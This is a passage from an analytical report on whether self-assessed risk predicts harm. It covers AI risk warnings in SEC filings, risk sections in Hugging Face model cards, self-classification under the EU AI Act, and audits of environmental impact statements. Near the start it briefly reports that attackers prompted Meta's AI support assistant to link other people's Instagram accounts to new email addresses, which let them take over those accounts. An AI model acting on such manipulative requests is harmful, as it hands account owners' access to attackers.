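| No change | 378 | 45% |
| New wording that added nothing about the risk | 368 | 44% |
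| More detail about the type of risk | 66 | 8% |
| A reference to the technology, product or harm involved | 23 | 2.7% |
| The company reported the incident itself | 10 | 1.2% |

In April 2026, hackers began prompting Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, which let them take over the accounts, including one belonging to the former Obama White House. Meta had warned in its January report of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents", so the incident counts as covered. Meta later revised its disclosure without acknowledging that the risk had materialised. Tesla was more forthcoming in July 2022, when it named its Full Self-Driving feature in a filing after a fatal crash.

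A company may leave a risk passage unchanged after a crash because it already expected occasional crashes. But companies also have legal reasons to word these passages carefully. Describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened can mislead investors, and the SEC has settled charges over this with Facebook and others. Omitting a risk is harder for private investors to challenge under the main anti-fraud rule, although the SEC can still act. These rules don't encourage a company to write frankly about a particular failure.

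### Why coverage doesn't show whether warnings predict incidents

Because Allmendinger and colleagues started with incidents, their study measures coverage but not discrimination. A simple formula shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a share d of all companies has disclosed a risk, and a share c of the incidents happens at those companies. Then c is the coverage, and the rate of incidents at disclosing companies compared with the others is

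rate ratio = [c ÷ (1 − c)] ÷ [d ÷ (1 − d)]

Coverage for system failures is 62%. If half of the companies had disclosed the risk, the ratio would be 1.6, and a warning would indicate more incidents than usual. If 80% had disclosed it, the ratio would be 0.4, and a warning would indicate fewer incidents than usual.

The researchers report how many companies disclosed each type of risk in each quarter, but their sample includes only companies that had at least one incident. Company size would complicate the comparison even with a complete sample. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents, and most of the five disclose more than the average company. Large companies have more users, more journalists watching them and more lawyers drafting their reports, so they would have more warnings and more recorded incidents even if no company knew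 anything about its own risks.

A fairer test would be to compare types of risk within each company and check whether Meta, for example, has proportionally more incidents of the types it names than similar companies that don't name them. Allmendinger and colleagues have published their data, which should allow a rough version of this test.

One of the paper's robustness checks shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, 1,000 times. The shuffled data gave the same overall coverage as the real data, 45%. Shuffling can hardly change the overall figure, so this match doesn't show whether the disclosures predicted incidents better than chance. For example, if a company warns about accidents but not disinformation, and has six accidents and four disinformation incidents in a year, its coverage is 60%. Shuffling redistributes the same ten labels among the same ten incidents,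 so six are still labeled "accident" and coverage is still 60%. The overall figure can change only in more complicated cases, such as when a company files a new report halfway through the year.

Shuffling does change which incidents appear to be covered. In this example, about 60% of both the accidents and the disinformation incidents would count as disclosed, instead of all the accidents and none of the disinformation incidents. The check is therefore a good test of the gap in coverage between kinds of harm. Shuffling produced coverage of 54% for system failures and 29% for social system harms, compared with real figures of 62% and 1%. So roughly 25 points of the 61-point gap reflect which companies and years the incidents come from, and the rest reflects which harms companies name. The gap was still 52 points among the 13 companies that had both kinds of incident, so the choice of sample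 is unlikely to explain it.

### Cybersecurity warnings before and after they became routine

Companies have warned investors about hackers for much longer than they have warned them about AI. *The Association between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security* (Wang, Rees and Kannan, 2009) compared 62 companies whose security breaches had been in the news between 1997 and 2008 with 62 randomly chosen companies that had no reported breach. Together, these companies had published 77 security risk factors. The researchers used text-mining software to group the risk factors by wording, then trained a simple classifier to predict from the group whether a breach had followed.

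The classifier was correct about 77% of the time, compared with about 56% for guessing "breach" every time, so the wording helped somewhat in predicting breaches. Companies that used verbs such as "implement" and "prevent" tended to have fewer breaches than those that used general nouns such as "disaster" and "interruption". A plausible reason is that companies with real precautions had something concrete to describe.

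This is evidence of discrimination, which the AI study can't provide, but it is fairly weak. The sample was small, and Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups that gave the fewest errors, which tends to make a classifier look more accurate than it is. Half of their companies had suffered a breach, a far higher share than in reality. If only 1% of companies had a breach each year and the classifier did equally well, about 3% of the companies it flagged would have one. That is about eleven times the rate among the others, so the flag would help an investor compare companies, but about 97% of flags would be false alarms.

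Later research suggests that warnings become less useful for predicting incidents when every company gives them. On 13 October 2011, SEC staff published guidance on how existing rules applied to cyber risks and incidents (Gerding, 2023). *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors* (Li, No and Wang, 2018) compared annual reports from before and after the guidance. Before it, companies that disclosed a cybersecurity risk were more likely to report an incident later. Afterwards, this association was no longer statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have unintentionally encouraged companies to disclose the risk regardless of its size.

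A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that the association disappeared, and the length of the cybersecurity discussion was also related to future incidents. Still, the explanation makes sense, because a warning can separate risky companies from safe ones only if the safe ones leave it out. Once a regulator has drawn attention to a risk, a safe company gains little by omitting the warning and could face awkward questions if it is hacked.

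Risk disclosures in company filings are usually boilerplate, generic text that a company repeats every year after its managers and lawyers have approved it. In *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, Adams and Moore (2025) studied 61 US public companies hit between 2018 and 2021 by ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. In their annual reports from the year before the attack, 98% of these companies discussed cyber risks they might face, but companies that escaped attack presumably wrote much the same thing. Only 57% of the attacked companies described how they tried to reduce the risk, and the median company made a single statement about this.

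In the year they were attacked, 87% of companies described damage from cyber incidents, but only 55% discussed how they had responded. A quarter never used the word "ransomware" in any of the annual reports that Adams and Moore examined. Even so, these companies were much more candid than those in the AI filings, where companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of incidents. The two figures measure different things, but part of the difference is probably that ransomware stops the company's own business, so investors want to know about it, whereas many AI incidents mainly hurt other people.

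AI disclosure seems to be following the same pattern as cybersecurity disclosure. Among the companies that Allmendinger and colleagues tracked, the share disclosing any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. The SEC has declined to write rules specific to AI, so this time companies have converged on disclosure without special guidance. If the trend continues, investors will learn less from the mere presence of a warning. The cybersecurity research suggests paying more attention to whether a company describes specific precautions.

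### Risk sections in 461,181 model cards

Securities filings describe a whole company, and lawyers check every word. Model cards are closer to the technology, since the people who built a model usually write them. Rao and colleagues collected every card on Hugging Face in July 2024. Few of them contained any original thinking about risk:

| Model cards | Number |
|---|---|
| All cards | 461,181 |
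| Cards with a section related to risk | 64,116 |
| Cards whose risk section had any substance | 9,668 |
| Cards with a unique risk section | 2,672 |

Only 14% of cards had a risk section, and 52,983 of those sections contained only the site's unfilled template. Many others were copies, perhaps because developers often adapt an existing model and keep its card. About 0.6% of all cards had a unique risk section. In October 2022, the site had far fewer cards, but 17% had a risk section and the average unique section was longer.

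Some risks developers described are too vague to test. One developer wrote that a model "makes mistakes". Another warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to fraud, political disinformation or nothing harmful. Other descriptions are precise enough to be useful, such as a warning that a model performs poorly on texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

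Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risk, including repeats, and to sort them into the seven broad categories of the MIT repository. They sorted 869 incidents from the AIID in the same way:

| Category | Share of risks developers mentioned | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
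| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical failures, which together account for about half of the incidents. They rarely mentioned misuse, which accounts for more than a fifth. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on 84% of a sample of 50 risks, and the categories overlap. Labeling errors and overlap could explain the small difference for misinformation, but the difference for misuse is too large for them to explain.

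Developers understandably give less attention to fraud than to bias or accuracy, which they can measure by running the model on test data. Fraud depends on how other people choose to use the model. Researchers covered misuse better, and it accounts for 17% of the risks in the MIT repository, which collects risks from published frameworks. Socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 18% of the repository's risks but only 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues consider this emphasis forward-looking because such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news.

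Copying also heavily affects the developers' percentages. The 37,401 mentions include repeats, so a warning about bias in a popular model card is counted again each time someone adapts the model and keeps the text. The percentages therefore show which warnings appear most often on Hugging Face, and these may differ from the warnings most developers would give if asked.

### Why mismatched categories say nothing about a single model

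Rao and colleagues compared totals across all models, without linking any incident to the card of the model that caused it. Such totals can suggest that developers misjudged the risks even when every developer named the right one. For example, 90 models might have cards warning about bias and 10 might have cards warning about fraud. If nine models in each group each caused one incident of the kind their card named, fraud would make up 10% of the warnings but 50% of the incidents. Developers would seem to have largely overlooked fraud, but the difference would arise because the models with fraud warnings were more dangerous or more widely used.

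Total warnings and incidents in each category can also match exactly when every developer was wrong. If one developer warns about bias and another about fraud, and each model causes the harm that the other developer named, there is still one warning and one incident in each category.

The warnings and incidents often concern different technology. About 62% of the models on Hugging Face were language models, while the AIID includes a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and a Google image search for "CEO" in which the first woman shown was a Barbie doll. Many of the incidents happened before July 2024, so they can't be used to test predictions in cards that developers wrote later. The comparison is most useful to people designing model card templates, who could add a question about fraud because developers seldom mention it unprompted.

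Data from Hugging Face could still support a much better test. The site lists models whether or not they cause incidents, keeps earlier versions of their cards, and counts downloads, which roughly measure use. Rao and colleagues have already linked each of the 2,863 distinct risks in their catalogue to particular models. Researchers would mainly need incident reports that identify the model involved. They would also have to account for popular models having both more careful cards and more opportunities to cause harm.

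## Self-classification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a provider to decide whether a system is high-risk before selling it, which is a more definite judgment than a securities filing or a model card requires. Providers of high-risk systems have duties such as managing risks, documenting the system and enabling human oversight. National authorities can later check the provider's classification.

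Even a system classified as high-risk rarely needs an outside assessment. Of the sensitive uses the Act lists, only biometric systems are currently subject to third-party assessment, so the developer of a high-risk hiring tool both classifies the tool and checks its compliance.

Article 6 contains the test for high-risk classification, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give many examples of how to apply it. The Act required guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the draft appeared on 19 May. Barnes & Thornburg's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that a senior Commission official said in January that the guidance needed to provide legal certainty and would take longer. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned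 to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 6 means.

### Products and listed uses

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people will use it for.

The product route, in Article 6(1), has two conditions. The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. Those laws must also require an outside body to check that the product meets the rules (a third-party conformity assessment).

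A component can count as a safety component because its purpose is to prevent harm, or because its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because a failure would only leave the family cold or with a higher bill.

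The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, has since changed this part of the Act. Lawmakers conceded that the original definition of a safety component was not clear enough for providers to apply. Article 6 now excludes systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control where safety isn't involved, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. The gas appliance example should therefore still hold.

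The second route covers uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

The Annex lists particular uses within each of these areas, so a system is not high-risk just because it is used in one of them. In employment, for instance, the list includes systems that evaluate job candidates but not a tool that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording, since that tool doesn't help to select anyone.

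### Four exemptions and a bar on profiling

A provider whose system has a listed use can still classify it as not high-risk under Article 6(3) if the system meets one of four conditions. The European Commission explains each with examples:

| Exemption | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" for a decision |
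| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past human decisions | Finding inconsistencies in how a teacher grades | Inferring criteria from old decisions and using them to propose a new one |
| A task that prepares for an assessment | Showing an official the laws relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

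Under Article 6(3), an exempted system must not pose a "significant risk of harm". However, the draft guidelines don't require a provider whose system meets one of the four conditions to assess that risk separately, even though some risk may remain. The Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly and ask whether the system materially influences a decision. If the final guidelines keep this approach, a claim of exemption won't include a prediction about harm that anyone could later check.

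A system that profiles people doesn't qualify for any of the exemptions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting who will do a job well is. The rule applies even if the people profiled aren't the ones the decision is about. For example, a tool that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions could qualify for the third exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

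Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Human involvement can help show that a task is only procedural or preparatory, but it doesn't change the system's purpose. Canada's Public Health Agency relied partly on a border officer's check when it judged that ArriveCAN's mistakes would do little harm. Under the Commission's approach, a provider couldn't use such a check to argue for a lower class.

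The European and Canadian methods can produce very different ratings for the same software. Canada's employment department rated its model for closing unemployment benefit cases at the lowest of four impact levels. In the EU, a similar model would very probably be high-risk, because the AI Act lists deciding who is eligible for public benefits as a high-risk use, and closing a case affects the outcome.

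### A CV-screening tool described as preparatory

Suppose a company sells software that compares CVs with a job description and labels each applicant a "strong", "possible" or "weak" match. Recruiters can read every CV and make all the decisions. The company wants to claim the fourth exemption, arguing that the software is only preparatory.

The software isn't part of a product covered by Annex I, so the first route doesn't apply. It does fall under Annex III, which lists systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The company therefore needs an exemption.

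The developer argues that the labels only prepare for the recruiter's assessment. According to the European Commission, software that converts file formats or sorts degrees into standard categories can be preparatory. Software that measures how well a candidate fits the job is already part of the assessment, because its output can affect who reaches the next stage. A recruiter with 400 applications may never open the ones labelled "weak". The draft guidelines classify a very similar tool that sorts candidates into "high fit" and "low fit" as high-risk, even though recruiters can override it.

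The software would probably count as profiling anyway, because it uses personal data to predict how suited someone is to a job. The company could then not claim an exemption, however little the tool influenced the recruiter.

Small changes to the product would change the result:

| What the tool does | Classification in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Ranks candidates or names a "top 5" | High-risk |
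| Searches websites and CV databases for people who meet a recruiter's criteria, and produces a shortlist | High-risk |
| Organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
| Confirms a lawyer's bar membership in an official register | Exempt |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt |
| Suggests improvements to a candidate's own CV, for the candidate only | Not a listed use |

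The second and third rows are hard to tell apart. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for five years' experience and a particular degree also gets a list of people who meet the criteria. The difference may be that the recruiter does the filtering, but most search software has to order the results, and ordering them by relevance resembles ranking. A provider could sincerely classify such a product as either exempt or high-risk.

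In explaining the third row, the Commission says the database performs a "narrow procedural task" but cites the exemption for preparatory tasks. The result is the same under either exemption, but if the Commission can mix them up, a small software company probably will too.

An exempt tool can also harm someone. If the database software misreads a foreign degree, the applicant may be left out of every search that requires a degree, without recruiters noticing. The provider could still have classified the software correctly, because the exemption depends on its intended purpose rather than how often it fails.

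### Disclaimers and split systems

Because a system's classification depends heavily on its intended purpose, a provider might try to avoid the high-risk class by describing its product carefully. The Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, sales materials, other statements and technical documentation. The European Commission would read these together, so banning hiring decisions in the terms of service would not keep a system out of the high-risk class if its advertisements promise to find the best candidates.

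This could affect general-purpose chatbots. The draft guidelines say that if a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose "will be deemed" to include them, particularly where the system's capabilities make those uses foreseeable. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's analysis, is more cautious, saying that the purpose "may potentially" include such uses. The difference matters to a company whose chatbot can screen CVs on request. Customers may also take on the provider's duties, for example when an employer turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool.

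A developer could also try to avoid the high-risk class by dividing a product into modules that each look harmless. The maker of the CV tool could sell one program that extracts qualifications, a second that calculates how closely they match the job and a third that displays the results. Under the draft guidelines, the authorities would assess these as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The same applies to AI agents that work together. A module can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed into that decision.

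ArriveCAN shows why this rule is sensible. Its scanner turned proofs of vaccination into data, much like the visa software that the Commission considers procedural because it converts scanned documents into text. But ArriveCAN also determined who was exempt from quarantine and sent everyone else orders that could confine them to their homes for two weeks. An assessor who looked only at the scanner would miss the part that issued these orders.

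The rule still relies on the provider to describe its product as a whole. An authority that sees only the entry for the first module may not know that the other two exist.

### When the duties begin

The July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems covered through product law.

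If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A company therefore has a reason to launch its CV-ranking tool in November 2027 instead of January 2028. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The first official incident reports may leave out many established products, which would make them a poor guide to how often high-risk systems cause harm.

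### Registration with fewer details

The July amendments kept the duties to document and register an exempted system, but shortened the registration form. Providers still have to say which of the four conditions they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise why they consider the system exempt or list the countries where they sell it. A rejected job applicant who looks up a CV tool could therefore learn that its maker considers it "preparatory", but not why. National authorities can ask to see the provider's written reasoning.

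The European Parliament and Council called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but also wanted to cut costs for systems that, if correctly classified, pose no significant risk. Authorities can demand a provider's written assessment only if they know the product exists, which they could learn from the register. Competitors, journalists and researchers could also use the register to challenge a doubtful claim.

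One argument against registration is that it covers trivial products. The Commission's examples of exempt systems include one that sends applicants a personalised email confirming that their application has arrived, and its maker would still have to register it. Thousands of entries like this would take up companies' time and make the few questionable ones harder to find.

Registration also puts candid providers at a disadvantage. A provider that admits its tool has a listed use and claims an exemption leaves a public record, while one that decides its tool has no listed use registers nothing, although it may have made the bigger mistake. The register will therefore omit some of the worst misclassifications.

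Keeping the register still seems right, because the shorter form makes each entry easy to file and authorities would otherwise have little idea where to look. Dropping the summary of reasons was probably a mistake. The provider has to write down its reasoning anyway, so publishing a few sentences of it would take little extra work and would help outsiders tell a scheduling tool from a ranking tool presented as one.

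### What authorities can fine

Article 80 of the Act provides for fines when a provider has misclassified a system in order to avoid the high-risk requirements. An authority may struggle to prove such strategic underrating, since the maker of the CV tool could say it believed its labels were preparatory. Internal emails or sales materials that promise to "cut your shortlist to five" would be much better evidence of its motives than the classification alone.

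Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is a separate offence. A provider that rewrites its reasoning after an authority asks for it could therefore be fined even if the authority can't prove why the provider chose the classification.

The European Parliament and Council made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for enforcing these rules on most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and on those integrated into very large online platforms. A CV tool that OpenAI built on one of its own models would generally fall under the AI Office, while a start-up's tool based on the same model would fall under a national authority. The AI Office can fine a provider for breaching any applicable part of the Act, which should include the duty to register. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover to make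 it cooperate with an investigation or correct a breach. For systems outside the AI Office's remit, national governments set the penalties, so the penalty for failing to register may vary by country.

### Whether people classify systems correctly

A provider can misclassify a system without trying to avoid the rules. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) studied how 78 employees of a global company applied the Act's categories using a web tool. The tool presented questions based on the Act, along with definitions, worked examples and an expert's contact details.

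The first 11 participants each classified a real AI project while at least two researchers watched. Their projects included software that monitors live video on trains for fights and a chatbot that answers questions about cybersecurity. Ten of them replied to a follow-up survey, and half agreed they felt confident using the tool on their own. With so few answers, the true share among similar employees could easily be a quarter or three quarters. The researchers also sometimes explained questions when asked, which may have made the task seem easier.

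The other 67 participants worked alone. Twenty-one said they had difficulty with particular questions, and nine of these mentioned the one about product safety law. To answer it, they had to know whether any of 20 EU laws covered their product and whether that law required a third-party assessment. Participants in the observed sessions also had trouble with the term "safety component", partly because the AI Act and other product laws define it differently. Lawmakers have since revised the AI Act's definition, but it is too early to know whether people find the new one easier.

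Schnitzer and colleagues observed several misclassifications, but they did not report how many or compare each participant's answer with an expert's, so the study did not measure accuracy. Confidence is a poor substitute for such a measure, because someone who misunderstands a legal term may still feel sure of the answer. The researchers warned that an engineer who knows "safety component" from machinery law could misclassify a system without noticing.

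Not all of the reported mistakes made systems look safer. When asked about prohibited uses, some participants thought of ways someone might misuse their system, although the question was about its intended purpose. This mistake would tend to raise the risk rating. Participants were helping with research, not filing a legal document, so they had little reason to cheat. Their errors are evidence of confusion, and a company with money at stake might make different ones.

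Companies could reduce honest mistakes by asking a specialist, but people may not do so when they should. Participants rated access to an expert as the most helpful form of support, but only six of the 67 opened the contact details. Schnitzer and colleagues note that someone who is unsure may continue with an answer that could be wrong. They recommend an official catalogue of classified examples, since participants used examples more than any other kind of help. The Commission's draft now provides many examples. However, few of the projects in the study's first group resembled the hiring and benefits systems for which the exemptions matter most.

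An earlier study by Hanif and colleagues came closer to measuring accuracy. They turned a draft of the Act into a decision tree and tested whether people without legal training could use it to classify AI systems correctly. Schnitzer and colleagues describe the results as early evidence that self-service classification is feasible. But the final Act differs from that draft, so the results don't show that people can apply the current exemptions.

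A proper test would ask providers and independent lawyers to classify the same systems, and would count ratings that were too low separately from those that were too high. Some systems would have no agreed answer. Schnitzer and colleagues cite research on facial analysis finding that some uses don't fit clearly into one category. For such systems, how often experts disagree with each other would be as informative as how often providers disagree with the experts.

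### Harm outside the high-risk class

Even if every provider classified its systems correctly, systems outside the high-risk class could still cause much of the harm. The class depends on a system's intended purpose, and the Act defines misuse as use outside that purpose, even when the provider could have foreseen it. Deliberate misuse accounts for a large share of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected. Some of the systems involved may have been high-risk for other reasons, but the misuse itself would not have made them high-risk.

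Since 2 December 2026, the EU's ban on "nudification" tools has covered systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, and also systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. A provider therefore can't escape the ban by saying that it intended its image editor for another purpose. This test fits what happened with Grok much better than Article 6 does.

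The Act's high-risk classification would also miss several of the best-known AI harms. Snap's My AI, Grok and ChatGPT were not built for any of the uses in Annex III. A general chatbot might count as high-risk under the Commission's approach to broadly marketed systems, but only because someone could use it to screen job applicants or assess credit. Annex III does not cover the risk that a teenager becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot. The Act also leaves most requirements for driver-assistance systems to vehicle law, although crashes involving these systems are among the clearest cases of physical harm from AI.

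The high-risk class could still help predict incidents if, for example, hiring tools cause more discrimination per system than average software. But rejected applicants rarely learn enough to report discrimination.

Under the Act, the Commission must remove an exemption if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that doing so is necessary to maintain the level of protection. Without incident reports from the providers of exempted systems, the Commission would have to rely on complaints, journalists and its own investigations for that evidence.

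## Environmental impact statements checked against what happened

Environmental impact statements have a much longer record than self-classification under the EU AI Act. They predict how a project, such as a dam or a road, will affect its surroundings, and since the 1980s researchers have compared these predictions with the actual effects of finished projects. Audits in the US and UK found that fairly few predictions were clearly wrong, but a great many were impossible to check.

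### Who writes a statement, and which projects are excused

*Environmental Impact Assessment* (Ortolano and Shepherd, 1995) explains that US law requires a detailed statement by "the responsible official" for major federal actions that significantly affect the environment. This official usually works for the agency that wants to build the project or is deciding whether to permit it. When a private company proposes the project, it supplies much of the information, often through consultants it pays. In the UK, the developer normally commissions and pays for the statement and submits it with the planning application. The predictions are therefore a kind of self-rating, since they tend to come from people who want the project to go ahead or from their consultants.

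Not every project gets a full statement. US agencies have used three levels of review, which Alexander (2011), in *The 2010 Oil Spill*, describes for Congress:

- an environmental impact statement, for actions that will have significant effects
- a shorter environmental assessment, for actions whose effects may or may not be significant
- a categorical exclusion, for types of action that the agency has already decided have no significant effect

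A categorical exclusion is in effect a low rating for a whole class of projects. The agency can reuse it for decades and has to review a project further only if it involves "extraordinary circumstances", such as the presence of endangered species.

Even a full statement may have little influence on a project. According to Ortolano and Shepherd, agencies often carry out the assessment after making the main decisions, so it leads to measures that reduce a project's effects more often than to changes to its size or location.

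### Audits in the US, Australia and the UK

Paul Culhane led the main US audit and reported it in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), the proceedings of a 1985 conference. He randomly drew 150 of the impact statements that agencies filed between 1974 and 1978. From these he chose 29 projects spread across five types, close enough together to visit and, where possible, old enough to have five years of results. The statements for these projects contained 1,105 forecasts. His team looked for evidence on 239 of the predicted effects in agency records and 120 interviews, then judged each effect separately.

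Some forecasts were precise and right. For example, the Army Corps of Engineers predicted that the reservoir behind Paint Creek Dam in Ohio would separate into layers in warm months, with a surface layer 10 to 20 feet deep and no oxygen near the bottom. Roughly monthly readings confirmed this, although the surface layer was usually closer to 10 feet. But fewer than a third of the results were this clear:

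| Result | Effects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the forecast, or arguably accurate | 69 | 29% |
| Within the range of a vague forecast | 64 | 27% |
| Otherwise hard to fault, such as "no impact" forecasts where none appeared | 21 | 9% |
| Larger or smaller than forecast | 35 | 15% |
| Forecast effect not visible in the data | 18 | 8% |
| Other partial errors | 12 | 5% |
| Contradicted the forecast, or a harm that it missed or understated | 20 | 8% |

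The share of forecasts that held up is 64% if the first three rows count as successes, but 29% if only the first row does. Culhane went no further than calling the forecasts "not inaccurate".

The Australian result sounds worse, but it is harder to interpret. R.C. Buckley reviewed 181 impact statements and found the predictions less than 50% accurate, according to *Who's Assessing the Assessments*, an article in the trade magazine Canadian Consulting Engineer that takes the figure from the ecological assessment writer Joanne Treweek. This could mean that fewer than half of the predictions were right, or that predicted and actual effects typically differed by more than a factor of two. Under the second reading, a correct prediction that a river would get saltier would count as very inaccurate if it was off by a factor of three on how much.

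The UK audit is the largest of the three by number of predictions checked. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions from 28 projects that had received planning permission, using site visits, interviews and documents. They could check only 488 of them. Of those, 383 were accurate or nearly accurate, which is a success rate of about 79%. As a share of all the predictions, the result looks very different:

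| Result | Predictions | Share of all 865 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate or nearly accurate | 383 | 44% |
| Inaccurate | 105 | 12% |
| Could not be checked | 377 | 44% |

The true success rate could be anywhere from 44%, if every uncheckable prediction was wrong, to 88%, if every one was right. The 79% figure is a good estimate for the whole set only if the uncheckable predictions were about as accurate as the rest. That would be doubtful if, for instance, consultants wrote more vaguely when they were unsure or when the likely answer was unwelcome.

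The UK's 79% also isn't directly comparable with the US figures, because Wood and colleagues excluded vague predictions and Culhane included them in his total. Without the second and third rows of the US table, 69 of the remaining 154 forecasts (45%) were close or arguably accurate. Much of the remaining gap could come from the UK category "nearly accurate", which may include errors in size that Culhane counted separately.

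Both audits found very few effects that the statements had not predicted. Wood and colleagues found six, and Culhane's interviews revealed three, two of which were minor and beneficial. This suggests that the statements covered the effects well, although interviews are a poor way to find effects that nobody was looking for.

### Why so many predictions could not be checked

Wood and colleagues give three main reasons: a lack of data, vague or ambiguous wording, and "time dependency", which presumably means that the effect depended on a date or project stage they could not observe.

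Vague wording was just as common in the US. Fewer than a quarter of the 1,105 forecasts included a number for the effect, and only one included a numerical probability that the effect would occur. This made it impossible to measure calibration for almost all of them.

One statement, for a group of apartment buildings in St. Paul, Minnesota, said that the school system had "sufficient capacity" for the new pupils. The local school had about 300 pupils at the time and had once had almost 600, so the forecast would have been correct if enrolment had fallen, stayed the same or doubled. Culhane considered the forecast sensible because officials needed to know whether the school would overflow. But it is of almost no use for grading the forecaster, because so many different outcomes would have made it correct.

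*Dealing with Uncertainty in Impact Assessment*, an article from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, suggests that practitioners may also leave out uncertainty to look confident and avoid challenge.

Even clear predictions can't be checked if nobody measures the result. Culhane's team found no adequate information on 29% of the effects it investigated, and physical effects such as water quality were the hardest to document. The agencies therefore often didn't know what effects their own projects had. *Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Dipper, 1998) found that checks of predictions after development were not widespread.

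Projects and their surroundings also change. The National Park Service proposed to make 115,807 acres of Grand Teton National Park an official wilderness, then enlarged the area to 122,604 acres after a survey. It managed the land as wilderness, but Congress never designated it. Culhane's team judged the forecast basically accurate, although someone who insisted on the legal status would have called it wrong. Graham Wood compared predicted and measured effects in three cases in *Post-development Auditing of EIA Predictive Techniques* (1999). To work out what a project caused, an auditor has to know what would have happened without it, and Wood notes that this baseline is often uncertain.

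### Whether the errors understated harm

Random errors and bias call for different remedies. If predictions miss in both directions, better models and measurements should help, and forecasters should give a range instead of a single figure. If the errors consistently favor the developer, better models may not help much, because the developer can choose convenient assumptions. It would make more sense to adjust new forecasts by the average past error, or to have someone without a stake in the project make them.

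The UK totals don't separate errors that understated harm from errors that overstated it. The US results give some indication:

| Type of effect | Audited | Larger than forecast | Smaller than forecast | Not visible | Harm missed or understated | Contradicted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 53 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Biological | 33 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Economic | 65 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
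| Social | 88 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Physical and biological effects are mostly harms, such as erosion or lost habitat. In these two rows, 12 effects were smaller than forecast or not visible, while six were larger, missed or understated. Another six contradicted the forecast. Even if all six were worse than predicted, there would be 12 errors in each direction. So there is no sign that agencies systematically understated environmental damage, though the numbers are small.

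Economic forecasts look more biased. Twenty effects were smaller than forecast or not visible, and only five were larger. Many of these forecasts were of benefits, so a smaller effect meant less benefit than promised. For example, the Corps of Engineers justified deepening a harbour channel near Boston by saying that it would let in deeper tankers. The number of deep vessels instead fell from between 30 and 50 a year to between 15 and 25, because the power station that received most of them closed. Such a shortfall need not involve dishonesty, but the overall pattern fits the common optimism about public works, whose costs also tend to overrun.

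Forecasts about controversial effects did worst, averaging 2.29 on Culhane's scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.80 for all forecasts. Promised precautions averaged 3.28, because agencies generally took them. That is encouraging for any rating that depends on precautions, but it doesn't show that the precautions worked.

### Accidents at four energy sites

The audits mostly cover the effects expected from a project's normal operation. In the same Environment Canada volume, Donald Hunsaker and Donald Lee looked at accidents instead. They chose four US energy projects that had impact documents, at least one accident and monitoring afterwards.

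| Site | What the documents predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
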